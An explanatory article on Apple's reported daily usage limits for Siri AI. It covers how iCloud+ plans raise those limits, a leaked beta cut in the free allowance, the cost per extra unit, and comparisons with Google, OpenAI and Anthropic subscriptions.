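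Shortcuts can call the larger AFM Cloud Pro model only on the 200GB plan and above. TecStudio reported that the 200GB plan includes five such calls a day. Apple's table lists limits up to 5, 10 and 20 times as high for the larger plans, which would be up to 25, 50 and 100 calls. Siri AI still uses the same model to answer free users' questions, such as the one about the bookshop, so Apple is charging mainly for control over the model. Apple is probably stricter with Shortcuts because an automation can run many times a day without anyone asking for it.

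This is a real paywall, of the kind that some outlets had predicted for Siri AI itself, but few people will notice it.

### Where iCloud+ does not help

In the UK, iCloud+ does not raise the limits. AppleInsider's *iCloud+ subscribers get higher Siri AI limits, but not everywhere* (2026) reported that Apple was withholding the increase from customers in some places and had given no reason. A British user who reaches the limit can only wait, even with a 12TB plan.

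The limits may also work differently in the UK. According to pdfu, Apple has turned on separate allowances for each feature in 16 regions, including the US, Canada, Australia, India, Japan and Mexico. Gizchina's *Siri AI's 20-Token Daily Limit, Is it too small?* (2026) explained that UK devices instead draw on one general pool. If so, making pictures could use up some of the allowance for Siri AI.

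### The reported cut from 320 to 20

At the start of December, Marteklas reported on the Polish site CHIP that the free allowance was about to fall by nearly 94%. Her source was a Reddit user who had examined system logs in the second beta of macOS 27.3. According to those logs, macOS 27.2 had allowed 320 Siri AI requests per device per day, and the beta allowed 20 units. Chawake (2026) repeated the claim in English the next day in *Siri AI daily limits could plunge by up to 94%*.

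The following table combines the Reddit user's figures with pdfu's.

| Category | macOS 27.2 | Free allowance in the 27.3 beta | One device with 2TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri AI | 320 | 20 | 100 |
| Image Playground and photo editing | 120 | 10 | 50 |
| AFM Cloud model in Shortcuts | 140 | 5 | 25 |
| Apple's server models in other companies' apps | Not reported | 5 | 25 |

The new figures are fairly credible. Two people looking at test versions for different devices both reported 20 units for Siri AI, 10 for pictures and 5 for Shortcuts. They may have seen each other's posts, so the reports may not be independent. A forger could also have chosen numbers to match Apple's published multiples. But pdfu's account includes many technical details that would be hard to invent and easy for other developers to check.

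The old figure of 320 is less well supported, since only the Reddit user reported it, and it is unclear whether it counted requests or units. Marteklas calls the old allowance requests and the new one units, and a single request can now use two or more units. If the old system counted whole questions, the cut is larger than 94%, because 20 units are enough for only about ten questions like the one about the bookshop. If it already counted calls to the servers, 94% is right.

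Either way, few people can have thought of 320 requests a day as a promise. Apple never advertised the figure, and reaching it would have taken a request every three minutes for sixteen hours. It looks more like a safeguard against runaway software and abuse than an allowance. That would also explain Apple's two statements in September, since Siri AI would already have had a daily limit, but not yet one that ordinary users might reach.

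Apple had a financial reason to lower the daily limit. At the earlier middle estimate of 0.11 cents per server request, one device on the free tier could cost Apple up to $10.56 a month under the old limit and up to $0.66 under the new one.

Some subscribers would also get less. In Marteklas's example, someone with three devices and a 2TB plan would go from a total of 960 requests a day to 140 units. Only the 12TB plan would allow more on a single device than macOS 27.2 reportedly gave everyone for free, and even a 12TB subscriber would have less than before if they used two devices heavily.

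Marteklas did not report any reply from Apple, and in late November Gizchina noted that Apple had not confirmed pdfu's numbers. The numbers come from the second beta, so Apple could change them before or after the final release. Apple's terms also allow the limits to vary. Customers who pay for "up to" five times the base limit are not guaranteed any particular number of requests, because Apple has not published that limit and it may change.

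### Whether 20 units a day is enough

Apple called its daily limit for Siri AI "generous", and it may be for most people, since Siri has so far received only about one request per device per day. Someone who asks Siri AI three or four real questions a day would use fewer than half of their units.

That average mostly reflects the old Siri, though. Each follow-up question to Siri AI that needs the servers uses at least one more unit, and planning a weekend away could easily take ten questions.

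The only evidence from everyday use is discouraging. Gizchina reported that Mahmoud Itani of Macworld reached the limit after a handful of fairly light tasks, despite having the 2TB plan. By pdfu's figures, he should have had 100 units on one device, enough for more than 30 tasks at three units each. Either his tasks used far more units than pdfu's example, the beta was miscounting, or the plan's extra units were not reaching his device. One person's experience with test software isn't enough to tell which. If light tasks do use 20 units each, the free allowance covers only one a day, which would be hard to call "generous".

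### What an extra request costs

The table shows what Apple charges for more Siri AI use if the leaked allowance is correct. Each figure is the plan's full price divided by the extra units it provides over 30 days.

| Plan | US price per month | Extra units per day | Extra units in 30 days | Price per extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200GB | $2.99 | 20 | 600 | 0.50 cents |
| 2TB | $9.99 | 80 | 2,400 | 0.42 cents |
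| 6TB | $29.99 | 180 | 5,400 | 0.56 cents |
| 12TB | $59.99 | 380 | 11,400 | 0.53 cents |

The 2TB plan is the cheapest per unit, but the differences are small. A question that uses two units costs between 0.8 and 1.1 cents. These figures are somewhat higher than the real price of the AI, because the same money also buys storage and extra allowances for pictures, Shortcuts and other apps. Someone who needs 2TB for their photos anyway pays nothing extra for the AI.

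They also understate the price per unit for nearly everyone, because few people use the whole allowance every day. Someone who upgrades to 2TB and uses ten extra units a day pays 3.3 cents for each.

People who already have a plan should look at the price of the next step up:

| Upgrade | Extra cost per month | Extra units gained in 30 days | Price per unit gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50GB to 200GB | $2 | 600 | 0.33 cents |
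| 200GB to 2TB | $7 | 1,800 | 0.39 cents |
| 2TB to 6TB | $20 | 3,000 | 0.67 cents |
| 6TB to 12TB | $30 | 6,000 | 0.50 cents |

The step from 2TB to 6TB is the worst value, costing twice as much per unit as the first step. It is also the step a heavy user is most likely to face, since 2TB is already more storage than many people need. Going from 50GB to 200GB is the best value and costs only $2, so most of Apple's new AI customers may come from that step, though Apple would need a lot of them to earn much.

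All of these prices are well above the middle estimate of what a server request costs Apple but below the high estimate of 1.3 cents. Apple also benefits from every unit that people pay for but don't use.

### How Google, OpenAI and Anthropic charge

Among Apple's main rivals, Google sold AI together with storage, as Apple does, while OpenAI and Anthropic sold it separately. The US prices below are from late 2025 and may have changed since.

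| Plan | Price per month | Cloud storage | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple iCloud+ 2TB | $9.99 | 2TB | Up to 5 times the free limit |
| Google One 2TB | $9.99 | 2TB | No major AI upgrade |
| Google AI Pro | $19.99 | 2TB | Better models and more use |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | None | Better models and more use |
| Claude Pro | $20 | None | More use and more features |
| Claude Max | $100 or $200 | None | 5 or 20 times the use in Claude Pro |

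Google is the closest comparison, but it sold the same 2TB with and without the AI, so customers could see that the AI cost $10 a month and decide whether it was worth that. Apple sells the storage and the AI only together. Customers who want the storage get a better deal from Apple, because the AI adds nothing to the bill. Apple has left its prices alone for now, but customers who don't want the AI can't tell whether they are paying for it.

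The Google plan also differed in giving customers access to more capable models, whereas iCloud+ subscribers mostly get more use of the assistant everyone already has. A limit five times higher gives people no reason to pay if they find Siri AI's answers poor.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold its Max plan in versions with 5 and 20 times the use included in Claude Pro, the same multiples Apple chose for 2TB and 12TB. But Claude Pro cost $20 a month and was meant for people who worked with the assistant for hours, while Apple's multiples start from a free allowance that might last for ten questions. Apple's 20-times allowance could therefore be smaller than Anthropic's 5-times allowance.

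OpenAI's limits for free users worked more like Apple's. In late 2025, people without a subscription could send ChatGPT's main model ten messages every five hours. After that, they could continue the conversation with a smaller, less capable model until the limit reset. A free Siri AI user who reaches the limit at lunchtime can make only simple requests until midnight.

### The case for tying AI to storage

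The main attraction for customers is a familiar bill. Many iPhone owners already pay for iCloud+, so they can get more from Siri AI without another account, app or $20 subscription. They also know the most they can spend. If Apple charged for each request, people would have to think about the price every time, and many would stop asking questions.

The arrangement also keeps Siri AI free for light users. People who pay more are mostly those who use Siri more or store more data. A family can share one plan, so a parent who rarely talks to Siri leaves more of the allowance for a teenager who talks to it often.

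Some people want more AI but not more storage. A person with 60GB of photos who needs 100 units a day has to rent 2TB and leave most of it empty. Apple could reply that $9.99 is half what a typical chatbot subscription cost in late 2025, even if the customer ignores the storage. That argument works for the two cheaper plans but not for the 6TB plan, where someone who only wanted the AI would pay $29.99 for 200 units a day and could have had a dedicated chatbot for $20. An AI upgrade without storage would serve these customers better, but Apple might earn less from people who would otherwise have bought both.

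Gizchina accepted that Apple should charge heavy users because servers cost money, but its main complaint was that Apple unfairly hid the numbers. Hackett compared Apple's table to a "Bezos chart", a joke about the Amazon founder's habit of presenting graphs without numbers. Apple has a reasonable defense, since requests differ greatly in cost, it is still learning how people use Siri AI, and a fixed number published now might have to be very low to be safe. Still, OpenAI published a message limit for its free users, and Apple could have given a typical range and warned that it might change. Instead, two months after the release of Siri AI, it published only the multiples.

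Others would prefer their devices to do more of the processing. Someone who has paid $1,000 for a phone with a fast AI chip may resent a limit on how often they can use its main new feature. One reason for the limit is that phones don't have enough memory for the larger models. Apple would also benefit from keeping work off its servers, even for subscribers, who pay a fixed price however much they use. But the more a phone can do by itself, the fewer people will need to upgrade their iCloud+ plans.

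Apple could partly meet this objection without better chips. When someone reaches the limit, the phone could try to answer advanced requests with its own smaller model, much as ChatGPT switched free users to a weaker one. Under Apple's terms, those requests are instead paused. Apple may have decided that a bad answer would hurt Siri's reputation more than no answer, which would be understandable after years of jokes about Siri.

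Siri's reputation also limits what Apple can charge. Viticci found it funny that people would have to worry about limits on models he considered "quite bad" next to the leading ones. Gizchina made a similar point after early reviews of Apple's HomeView display found that Siri AI still failed at some basic tasks, and Marteklas thought the limits gave people the best possible reason to open a competitor's app. She is probably right about general questions, because people can easily switch to a free chatbot. Apple's advantage is in requests that depend on the user's own messages, photos and apps, which a rival's app on an iPhone can't search as freely. People who use Siri AI mainly for those requests have a better reason to pay for more of it.
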